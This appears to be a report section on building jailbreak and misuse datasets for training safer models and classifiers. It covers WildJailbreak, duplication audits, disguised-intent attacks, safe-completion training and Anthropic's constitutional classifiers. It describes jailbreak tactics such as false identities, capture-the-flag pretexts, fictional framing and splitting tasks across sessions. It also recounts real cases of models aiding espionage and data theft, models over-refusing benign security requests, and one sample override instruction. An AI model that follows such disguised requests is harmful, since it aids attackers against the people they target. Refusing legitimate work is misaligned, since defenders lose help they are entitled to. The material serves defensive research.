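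On Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, WildTeaming averaged 88.1%. PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises its attacks on another, averaged 59.5%. AutoDAN, which evolves new prompts from human-written ones, averaged 19.4%. WildTeaming's average is about 4.5 times AutoDAN's, which is the largest ratio in the published results and presumably the basis of the claim.

AutoDAN scored so low because it kept producing near-copies of one attack. A method that always finds exactly one distinct attack scores 100% on the first count and 0% on the other four, for an average of 20%, so even a perfect score would be only five times higher. WildTeaming's advantage over PAIR was between 1.1 and 1.5 times across six models. All three methods had similar success rates at finding a single attack that worked on Vicuna-7B: 93.1% for WildTeaming, 94.3% for PAIR and 89.3% for AutoDAN. The headline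 figure therefore mostly reflects variety, and it comes from the comparison with AutoDAN, the weaker rival. Developers need variety in a training set, so the smaller advantage over PAIR is still a useful gain.

WildJailbreak remains in wide use. Two papers from October 2026 rely on it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) took about 70% of its public red-team requests (48,429 of 69,454) from the dataset, and *ReSI* (2026) used the training portion as safety data for a new defense and the test portion to evaluate it. Other public collections partly repeat WildJailbreak. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that WildGuardMix, a popular dataset for training moderation models, derives from it, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other may be testing on material that overlaps with the training data. Merged collections carry the same risk on a larger scale. The largest one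 that *SoK* (2025) could assemble contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources.

### The price of automatic generation

WildTeaming took its tactics from people, but newer systems automate more of the work. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which generates attacks on AI agents, reports generation costs of at most $0.10 per successful attack. At that price, the average prize in Anthropic's contest would cover more than 137,000 successful attacks.

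The two prices are for different things, since the contest winners had beaten a system that Anthropic built specifically to stop them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why people and programs are hard to compare in general. A program may make orders of magnitude more attempts, each at very little cost. Human contestants range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so their average result understates what the best of them can do.

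Many generated attacks are also similar to each other. WildTeaming had to thin out prompts that began with the same few phrases, and it warns that its dataset may carry the style of the models that wrote it. A model trained on such data could learn to recognize that style and still fail when a person phrases the request differently.

### How collections go wrong

Near-duplicates are the easiest fault to measure. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used dataset, with one another. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% had at least one near-identical match. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85. There is no agreed threshold, and short requests about crime may resemble one another more than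 mathematics problems do. But even at 0.99, where requests are almost exact copies, more than 11% of AdvBench was duplicated.

Duplicates make a test look more precise than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found that 38 of its 200 harmful questions were redundant, leaving 162. Error margins that treated all 200 questions as independent were therefore too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or about 1.11. Duplicates are a bigger problem when one copy is in the training data and the other is in the test, because the model can then pass without having learned anything general. Keeping all variants of a request in the same set prevents this.

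Comparing text does not catch variants that use different words but combine the same tactics. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares their components instead. For each pair of variants, it divides the number of components they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every variant contains. If *n* equally weighted variants all overlap by the same amount *ρ*, its formula for the effective number of variants reduces to

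*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

Ten variants with an overlap of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, separate variants. A collection of a million variants may therefore contain far fewer separate ideas.

Stale attacks have success rates near zero even before any new training. Deniz and colleagues report that models already average 97.5% on one older group of safety tests and at least 99% on another, which leaves almost nothing to improve or compare. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) dealt with this by keeping only cases in which the model refused a plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Developers have to repeat this filtering for each new model because even closely related models can fail on different prompts, as Chang and colleagues showed.

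Deleting old attacks for good would be a mistake. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, tests every new model against techniques that have worked before. It says in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it had eleven jailbreaks for Fable 5 before the Amazon report drew attention. This is the company's own count and does not show how serious the jailbreaks were. Anthropic said at the end of June that the jailbreaks reported to it so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

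An overall success rate can hide narrow language coverage. Suppose a test has 950 English attacks, of which 2% succeed, and 50 in other languages, of which 40% succeed. The overall rate is only 3.9%. Reporting each language separately would expose the problem, provided each has enough prompts. The danger has been known for years, and *WILDTEAMING at Scale* cites earlier work that used languages with little training data to jailbreak GPT-4. Machine translation can fill the gap cheaply, but someone who knows the language should check that the translated request still means the same thing.

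Any rewording can lose the original request in this way. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a defense that compares incoming prompts with known jailbreaks. When a language model reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to make them look less familiar, 1.4% of them succeeded, compared with 4.9% of the originals. The paper suggests that the changes may have removed part of what made the attacks work. If so, the lower rate is little evidence of how the defense would handle a skilled attacker's rewording.

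When a success rate falls after rewording, a developer should read a sample of the variants and check whether they still ask for the same harmful thing. This check matters even more for training data. WildJailbreak pairs each jailbreak with the refusal written for the direct request, so if a rewrite has become harmless and the filters miss it, the model learns to refuse a harmless request.

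## Examples of disguised intent and their harmless look-alikes

A request can serve an attack without containing any alarming words. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, used against Ukraine. The malware prompted an open-weight model for commands to gather information about a computer and copy office documents into a folder. An administrator preparing a backup could request much the same commands. The prompts contained no jailbreak or lie about who was asking, and they gave no reason for the request.

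Training data needs separate examples of disguised intent, because a developer who collects only jailbreaks will miss requests like these, which look harmless even when worded plainly.

### False identities, false purposes and divided projects

An attacker can lie about who they are or what the answer is for, or hide a harmful project by splitting it into harmless-looking requests.

The simplest way to fake an identity is to claim it without evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), researchers told several models that the user was their developer. ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen and Mistral all replied that they could not verify this from the conversation alone, and Llama 3.2 continued to refuse requests for sensitive internal information. The hosted models gave similar reasons, saying that a typed claim is not evidence and that they had no employee records or credentials to check it against.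 The researchers recorded separately whether a model accepted an identity and whether this changed what it would do. Training examples need the same distinction, since a model can accept a claimed job title and still refuse the request.

An unverified claim of authorization shouldn't count against the user either, as it seemed to for the students in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Among prompts with security-sensitive words, models refused 28.7% of those without such a claim and 50.0% of those with one. A training set should therefore include truthful claims as well as false ones.

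False purposes are harder to dismiss because many of them are also common, honest reasons for asking. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. When the attacker claimed to be playing capture-the-flag, a type of security competition, Gemini provided help that could be misused to exploit the system. Google noted that the same questions would have been benign if a real player had asked them. The attacker later used the same excuse for other work. An Iranian group claimed to be a student finishing a university project.

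Sometimes a request contradicts its cover story. *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a hacker who told Claude that an attack on Mexican government agencies was part of a bug bounty. When the instructions included deleting logs, Claude objected that legitimate bounty hunters need to document their actions. The hacker changed approach and eventually got past the safeguards, although Claude still refused some later requests. The transcript came from Gambit Security, a startup launching publicly that day, but Anthropic confirmed the jailbreak and banned the accounts. Such an example is useful for training because the text contains evidence of bad intent even though the stated purpose is plausible.

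A harmful project split across several requests may leave no such evidence in any one of them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tests this with 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work. A language model split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The researchers then ran each subtask separately through three safety classifiers to check that it looked harmless. The right response to most of these subtasks, taken alone, is to help. Only the sequence is harmful, so a dataset of single requests cannot represent the attack.

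Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, label whole conversations. They start from 582 harmful projects and 583 benign counterparts. In each harmful conversation, they mark the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the attacker's goal. The monitors they tested were good at telling harmful conversations from benign ones but poor at flagging the harmful ones within that stretch.

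### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement with the same title, Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

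The campaign's operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. Their software split the attack into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The software also kept track of the overall operation, so Claude carried out the tasks without seeing the wider malicious context.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but doesn't specify which signals led to the detection. It spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. It also improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Monitoring stopped the campaign only after some intrusions had succeeded.

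Labeling the campaign's individual requests "refuse" in a training set would be a mistake, because many of them would also appear in an honest security test. The full sequence is more informative. For example, the attackers had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which a client would be unlikely to ask a tester to do. A useful training example would include the cover story and enough of the later work to show that the story was false.

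Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the campaign's methods have since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

### Pairing harmful requests with look-alikes

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 harmful requests presented as security assessments, pairs each with a refusal, and includes no harmless assessments. A model could get every example right by refusing anything that looks like a security assessment. If the developer adds a similar but harmless request for each harmful one, refusing them all gets half of the examples wrong. Training then favors relying on whatever differs between the two sets, which should be the harmful objective if the requests are well matched.

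WildJailbreak includes many harmless prompts in jailbreak form, but balances them across the whole collection. The dataset behind *REINS* (2026) instead matches each disguised harmful prompt with a safe prompt that shares its subject area and framing. For instance, a harmful request written as an enterprise security assessment is paired with a safe one written the same way. Other pairs use scientific fieldwork, screenplays or game design documents.

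Harmful and harmless requests can also differ in ways unrelated to intent. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenSafeIntent* that the malicious prompts in an ordinary collection may be more technical or specific than the benign ones, and a model might respond to that difference rather than to intent. They built 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task. The versions have the same level of detail and complexity, and four paraphrases of the dual-use version test whether small changes in wording affect the answer. The benchmark covers seven areas of harm, including cybersecurity.

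Uppaal and colleagues report the share of all responses that are safe, and also a stricter score, the share of matched sets in which the model is safe on all three versions. Suppose two models are each safe on two thirds of prompts. The first gives unsafe answers to the dual-use version in every set and is safe on the rest, so it scores 0% on the stricter measure. The second fails on all three versions in a third of the sets and on none elsewhere, so it scores 67%. The average doesn't show that the first model fails whenever intent is ambiguous. In the paper's results, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe across whole sets more often.

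The results also suggest that vague, high-level answers are a poor training target for ambiguous dual-use requests. The researchers found that such answers were often unsafe because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that task concretely. A language model graded the answers, so these findings depend partly on its criteria for unsafe content.

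Matched sets of prompts cannot fully reproduce disguised intent. OpenSafeIntent used a judge model to check that each prompt's intent could be identified from its wording, and discarded sets that still failed after revision. The remaining malicious versions therefore reveal their purpose, so they don't represent a competent liar, who would send the benign version.

### The *Intent Laundering* audit

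Many public safety datasets have the opposite problem: their requests announce that they are harmful. In *Intent Laundering*, published in February 2026, Golchin and Wetter examined AdvBench and HarmBench against three criteria for realistic attacks:

- **Ulterior intent:** the attacker hides a harmful purpose behind a benign-looking request.
- **Careful construction:** the attacker designs the request to get past safety filters.
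- **Unfamiliarity:** the request differs from everyday prompts.

The first two criteria fit disguised intent well, but the third fits jailbreaks better. The tasks in the espionage campaign worked because they resembled everyday security work. A dataset that accepted only unusual prompts would leave out some of the most realistic attacks.

To study the wording, the researchers combined the two datasets and listed the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. They left out common words and instructions such as "write", then highlighted what they call triggering cues. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", combine neutral words that become alarming in context. They concluded that the datasets rely on such cues far more than real attackers do.

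The frequency lists show that alarming phrases are common, but not how many requests contain one. The researchers also did not compare the datasets with a collection of real attacks, so their claim that even unskilled attackers rarely write this way is an assumption.

They next had a language model rewrite the requests to remove the cues, and added a third dataset, StrongREJECT, to see whether the results held beyond the first two. Models that had refused nearly all of the original requests gave harmful answers to most of the rewritten ones.

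The researchers took this as evidence that the models had been refusing mainly because of the cues. But besides removing the alarming words, the rewriting also moved requests into fictional settings such as game worlds, and fiction was already a common jailbreak tactic. The experiment never tested either change alone, so the rise in harmful answers could come from the missing words, the fictional setting, or both.

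The grading is less of a concern. GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, which could have introduced bias, but the researchers compared 100 of its judgments with the majority view of three human experts. Its judgments matched theirs 90% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe and 94% on whether it was practical. The standard for success was also stricter for the rewritten requests, because an answer counted only if it was both unsafe and practical.

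The competition data also suggest that words are only part of the explanation. The refusal rates in *Defensive Refusal Bias* imply that only about 5% of prompts contained offensive security terms and that roughly seven in eight refusals were of prompts without them. A reaction to those terms alone therefore cannot explain most of the refusals, although the study's list of terms is narrower than Golchin and Wetter's idea of a cue.

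The safest conclusion from the audit is that a high refusal rate on AdvBench or HarmBench is weak evidence of how a model will handle the same request in another form. Golchin and Wetter go further and suggest that developers' private training data probably has the same weakness, because their rewrites worked on models from many companies. A shared vulnerability to fictional framing would explain that result equally well.

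Plainly worded examples still belong in the training data, because some attackers do ask plainly, at least at first, as did the one who later posed as a capture-the-flag player. *PurpCode* (2025), a project to train safer coding models, combined real users' direct, goal-driven requests with prompts written by experts or language models. The real requests were mostly about intrusion techniques, while the written ones covered ten cybersecurity categories more evenly. Using both gave the model a wider range of subjects and styles.

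Plain examples also provide a baseline. If a model answers a disguised request, a tester can attribute this to the disguise only after checking that the model refuses the plain version. Han and colleagues' method, which trains a model to treat a jailbroken request like the direct one, first needs a correct response to the direct request. Plain examples are also easier to label, because annotators don't have to guess at the purpose. Results from plain examples alone are misleading when a developer reports them as resistance to real attackers.

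### When the text is identical

Suppose 100 people send identical requests, and 95 of them are defenders and five are attackers. A rule based only on the text must treat them all alike, which means either refusing 95 defenders or helping five attackers.

Answering at random does not avoid the problem. A model that answers with probability *p* will, on average, refuse 95(1 − *p*) defenders and help 5*p* attackers. At *p* = 0.5, it would refuse 47.5 defenders and help 2.5 attackers. A more capable model or a human expert who saw only the text would face the same choice.

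More training data cannot help either. Even if the developer knew everyone's purpose and labeled the requests accordingly, the training set would contain the same text 95 times with an answer and five times with a refusal. A model could learn at most that the request is harmful 5% of the time, and the developer would still have to decide whether 5% is too much. Refusing does less harm overall only if helping one attacker is more than 19 times as bad as refusing one defender (95/5 = 19). Whether it is that bad depends, like the safety margin, on how much harm the request could do.

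This is the reason to label such requests by the activity they involve, as Linder and colleagues propose and as Anthropic's four categories mostly do. The labels are then at least consistent, although a model trained on them will still refuse some legitimate users and answer some malicious ones.

A partial answer can do less harm than a refusal or a full answer. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, count responses that are useful but withhold operational details separately from refusals and full answers. If defenders mainly need to know how to fix a flaw and attackers need working code to exploit it, explaining the fix helps most of the 95 and gives less help to the five. But everyone still receives the same answer, so a defender who needs the code to test the fix will not get it.

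Real requests from attackers and defenders are rarely identical, and longer ones often contain clues, such as the instruction to delete logs in the Mexican case. But as attackers get better at imitating defenders, a rule that considers only the text of a request approaches the limit described in the example.

### What history and verified identity add

Conversation history can distinguish attackers from defenders whose latest messages are the same. Suppose four of the five attackers, but only one of the 95 defenders, asked earlier how to hide evidence of their work. Refusing those five people would deny help to four attackers and one defender, while one attacker would still get help.

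Conversation history can lead models to mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. Yang and colleagues gave eight models 75 cybersecurity requests, first directly and then after a dialogue that worked through the same task in steps. The models fully complied with 74.2% of the direct requests and 57.2% of those that followed a dialogue. Compliance with the ambiguous and high-risk requests together fell from 61.5% to 40.8%, but compliance with clearly benign requests also fell, from 199 of 200 to 180 of 200, so some of the added refusals were mistaken. Some models were apparently using the context, because 57 of the 105 responses that changed from compliance to refusal mentioned the earlier dialogue, compared with 14 of the 298 that continued to comply.

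The same researchers found that conversation history can influence a model even when it reveals nothing about the user. They placed invented assistant replies before 50 ambiguous requests. The models complied 75.3% of the time with no history, 57.8% after the invented replies had refused the request and 81.0% after they had accepted it. Training examples with long conversations therefore need matched histories as well as matched requests, so that a model learns which earlier details matter instead of repeating its previous decision.

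Even a complete conversation may cover only a small part of an attack. The operators of the 2025 campaign could split their work across sessions because their own software kept track of it. To detect such an attack, a developer has to connect activity across sessions and sometimes across accounts. The model can't do this by itself, however much it is trained on single conversations.

Verified identity adds information that an attacker cannot supply just by typing. If 90 of the 95 defenders joined a vetted access program and no attackers got in, only ten of the identical requests would still come from the public, five from defenders and five from attackers. Refusing all ten would stop every attacker and turn away five defenders instead of 95.

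That calculation assumes that the person using an account is its owner. In its 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes criminals who steal API keys, the codes that give software access to a model. Anything they do with a stolen key looks like the owner's activity. One activist hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programs.

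Verification also cannot establish what a correctly identified person intends to do. One attacker in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, a check of the attacker's bounty record would have found genuine payments.

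## Training a model or a classifier on the data

A developer can train the main model on a labeled collection, train a separate safety classifier on it, or do both, as Anthropic does. A classifier needs only a label for each example. To train the main model, the developer must also decide what a good response looks like, and refusal is not always the best choice.

### Refusal, partial help or full help

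*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a weakness of training a model only to refuse or to comply. In its example, OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. The model had learned to react to the user's apparent intent, so a small change in wording determined whether it provided the information.

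The OpenAI researchers trained models to consider the safety of the answer instead. The model should answer harmless requests in full. On subjects the policy restricts but doesn't forbid, it should give high-level guidance without operational details. If it can't safely help even in part, it should refuse, briefly explain why and suggest alternatives. It should also refuse when a user states a harmful aim, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

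Training has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, a reasoning model receives each prompt together with the relevant safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI trains the new model on the rest without the policy text in the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy from memory. In reinforcement learning, each response gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

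*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose someone asks how to exploit a flaw. Full instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and an explanation of how to fix the flaw might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Helpfulness can't make up for a seriously unsafe answer. A refusal that offers good alternatives can also get a high reward, because the alternatives count as helpful.

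To test the method, the researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, the category that includes cybersecurity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly less severe. Human reviewers also compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's more helpful 30% of the time.

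The automated helpfulness scores rose most on malicious prompts, but part of that gain comes from the scoring scale. The four-point scale gave a bare refusal 1 and a response with safety advice 2, so a model that explained its refusals would score higher. The human reviewers did not use this scale, which suggests that the improvement is real.

Refusals are still the easiest responses to label and check, and they suit openly malicious requests. Partial help is better for many dual-use requests, but Uppaal and colleagues found that even vague answers can leak useful information. An attacker who splits a project into separate requests could collect several such answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) more cautiously keeps the same boundary between refusing and answering but makes the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

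### What happened when WildJailbreak's parts were missing

The mix of examples matters as much as the responses. In 2024, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model several times, leaving out different parts of WildJailbreak. The full training mix combined 300,000 general examples with 50,000 of each of WildJailbreak's four types. The researchers first removed every refusal from the general data, because some of those responses began by refusing and then complied.

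The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the models refused harmless look-alikes, in percent.

| Safety data used | Direct attacks that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Direct look-alikes refused | Jailbreak-form look-alikes refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four types | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
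| Direct requests only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Direct harmful requests only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Jailbreak-form requests only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 54.8 |

When trained without harmless examples, the model resisted jailbreaks slightly better but refused more than half of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to refuse requests based on their form.

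Training only on direct requests did little against jailbreaks. A model trained only on requests written as jailbreaks still answered about a fifth of the direct harmful ones, which is another reason to keep direct requests in the training set.

The 1.7% success rate for jailbreaks makes the model look safer than it is, because the same method generated the training and test prompts. The safety data still greatly reduced failures on a separate collection of human-written jailbreaks, from 66.0% for the model without safety data to 14.0% for the model with all four types. The model with all four types lost little general ability, scoring 1.7% lower than the model without safety data on one general test and 7.7% higher on another.

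The researchers also varied the amount of data. Adding 2,000 safety examples helped considerably, but getting more than 95% satisfactory responses took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones. The quality of the responses in the data also mattered. A model trained on older public safety datasets gave in to 66.0% of direct attacks, more than the model with no safety data. The researchers suspect this happened because those datasets consist of pairs in which one answer is merely better than the other, so even the better answer can be a poor one to imitate.

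### Training in rounds

A fixed collection can't include attacks nobody has invented yet. Another approach is to generate attacks against the current model, train on those that succeed, and repeat. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) did this with an attacking model based on Hermes 4 and a defending model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

The attacker rewrites harmful requests and learns from a reward. The researchers gave it no jailbreaks to copy, so it had to discover its own. Its reward is a bypass score multiplied by an intent score. The bypass score is zero if the target refuses, and otherwise depends on how specific and convincing the answer is. The intent score measures how well the answer fulfills the original request. If a rewrite gets a detailed answer (bypass score 0.9) but has become almost harmless (intent score 0.1), multiplying gives a reward of 0.09. Averaging would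 give 0.5, which would encourage the attacker to ask for harmless things.

The researchers then trained the defender on the successful rewrites in two stages. The first stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0 for complying, at least 0.55 for any refusal, and more for a refusal that explained itself and redirected the user. After this stage, the defender refused only 48% of the rewrites. The method compares several answers to the same prompt, so it provides little training signal when all of them comply. In the second stage, the researchers therefore sampled many answers from the partly trained defender and fine-tuned it on its best refusals, along with refusals of plain requests and ordinary helpful answers. If the defender never refused a rewrite, another language model supplied the refusal.

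The researchers tested the defender against five attack methods it had not trained on and scored its responses with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round (a 43.2% reduction) and to 0.115 after three (76.0% in total).

Some attacks were much harder to stop than others. On the JailbreakBench test set, AutoDAN's score fell by 74.9% in the first round, but PAIR's fell by only 19.9%. The defender refused 11% of PAIR's attacks, the same as before training. PAIR revises its attack after each refusal, while the defender had trained only on single messages. Requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Hmong became more effective on this test set. Their score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, though both scores are low.

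The researchers also trained the defender on attacks from PAIR instead of their own attacker. PAIR's scores then fell by 72–87%, but persuasion-based attacks remained almost as effective as before, and the average reduction was only 28.6%. This is good evidence against training on a single attack method. The researchers also argue that their attacker discovered framings common to many jailbreaks because it had no templates to copy. However, they didn't compare it with a varied human-made collection such as WildJailbreak, which might have worked just as well.

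The defender also refused many legitimate requests. It refused none of 100 ordinary prompts, but those came from the same source as its harmless training examples and did not resemble attacks. It answered only 44.4% of 250 XSTest prompts, which are safe but look dangerous, and only 8% of safe prompts set in games or fiction. Its score on a general conversation test also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. The researchers defend the refusals of fiction as a targeted response to a common jailbreak tactic. But the WildJailbreak results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that CHASE trained on disguised harmful requests without harmless ones in the same disguise. Adding such harmless requests might avoid much of the loss of usefulness. The researchers measured this loss in the first round and report no matching figures for the third, so it is unknown how much usefulness the defender lost in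 achieving the 76.0% reduction.

### Training a model to fail harmlessly

In CHASE's later rounds, the attacker raised its success rate against the defender from 51% to 76%, but the answers it obtained became much less convincing and specific. Each successful attack can therefore do less harm even as attacks succeed more often. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such harmless failures deliberately.

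In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that attracts intruders. The researchers use the term for a response that stays on the topic of a harmful request and looks harmful, but contains nothing an attacker can use. They had an uncensored model write thousands of these responses and explain why each would not work.

Their training penalizes both honeypots and truly harmful answers, so the model should still refuse if it can. An additional term makes the honeypot the lesser of the two evils. If *s*(*y*) is the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in answer *y*, this term is

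−log σ(β[*s*(honeypot) − *s*(harmful) − *m*]).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, *m* is a margin, and β controls how strongly the term responds to differences. The term shrinks as the honeypot becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. An attack that gets past the refusal is then more likely to produce a useless answer.

Most automated judges flagged the honeypots as harmful almost as often as truly harmful answers, at combined rates of 90.6% and 93.3%. A stricter judge, which tested for usable instructions, flagged 36.1% of the honeypots and 78.2% of the harmful answers. The honeypots were therefore much less useful to an attacker, but by that judge's measure more than a third still contained something usable.

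The researchers added honeypots to two existing defenses and tested each on two models of about eight billion parameters, using two kinds of attack. The attack success rate, averaged over several judges, fell in seven of the eight combinations, and the mean drop across all eight was about 12 percentage points. For example, with one defense on Qwen-3 8B, the success rate of an attacker that learned from its earlier attempts fell from 74.0% to 53.0%.

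The exception was Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking, a defense that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers. Adding honeypots raised the same learning attacker's success rate from 47.4% to 54.6%. The attacker also obtained usable instructions more often, up from 12.7% to 20.0%, so the failures became more harmful as well as more frequent. The researchers had chosen the training settings using a different kind of attack, and those settings did not help against this one.

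In another experiment, the weakest preference for honeypots led to the fewest usable harmful answers. The strongest preference raised the attack success rate from 58.1% to 66.4% but lowered the share of successes that contained usable instructions from 58.1% to 43.2%. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall rate of usable harmful answers, which fell from roughly 34% to 29%. With the weakest preference, it was about 25%.

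Honeypot training lowered accuracy on general tests by at most about 1.5 points. Those tests cover subjects such as science and mathematics, so they give little evidence of how the model would respond to a borderline request from a security professional. A plausible but useless answer could be worse for that person than a refusal, because they might not realize the model had declined to help.

### Classifiers built from written rules

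*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains safety classifiers from a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The constitutions covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not cybersecurity, but the method could apply to any written policy.

A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item on the list. The researchers then translate and paraphrase them, put them into known jailbreaks, and have a language model generate new attacks. They also add harmless text to limit over-refusal. If the policy changes, a developer can edit the rules and generate new data instead of relabeling the old data by hand. One classifier reads the user's input, and a second reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

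Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version, and about 183 actively took part. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none found a universal jailbreak. But this version was too strict for real use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website.

The attackers' prompts also allowed a rare direct comparison between classifiers and refusal training, in which the classifiers reduced successful attacks much more. On a sample of these prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding an input classifier to the safety-trained model reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates are all low because the attackers had reworded many requests so heavily that even the model with no safety training rarely gave a harmful answer.

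A later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an additional 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Larger classifiers, more training data and more ways of transforming the examples all improved results. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty still found one universal jailbreak.

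*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identified two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that seemed harmless without the question, so that the output classifier missed it. The new design replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question.

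Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the new one, so the rate fell by about half. At the old rate, they would have found only about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference by itself is weak evidence of an improvement. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Two changes greatly reduced the compute the system needs. First, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself. Second, the final system uses probes, which are very simple classifiers that read the main model's internal activity. Probes add almost no compute because the main model has already produced this activity.

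The final system used 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and roughly 27 times less than the older design, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. The conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a rate of 0.036% for the two-stage system without probes. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty program found some for the two-stage version without probes, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

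These refusal rates would probably be higher for cybersecurity, because legitimate security work often resembles an attack. Few people ask a general assistant about anything close to chemical weapons, and Sharma and colleagues found more mistaken refusals among chemistry questions than in overall traffic. The classifiers also protect a model only while the developer hosts it.

### When an attack's form predicts its label

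A classifier can learn the same bad habit as the model that trained only on WildJailbreak's harmful requests. Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, trained a classifier that gives each input two separate labels. One says whether the content is safe, and the other says whether the input is adversarial, meaning that it tries to manipulate the model. An instruction to ignore everything above and say hello, for example, is adversarial but safe. Adding up the rows of their training table gives these totals:

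| Form | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 71,972 | 21,076 | 77.3% |
| Not adversarial | 59,224 | 175,442 | 25.2% |

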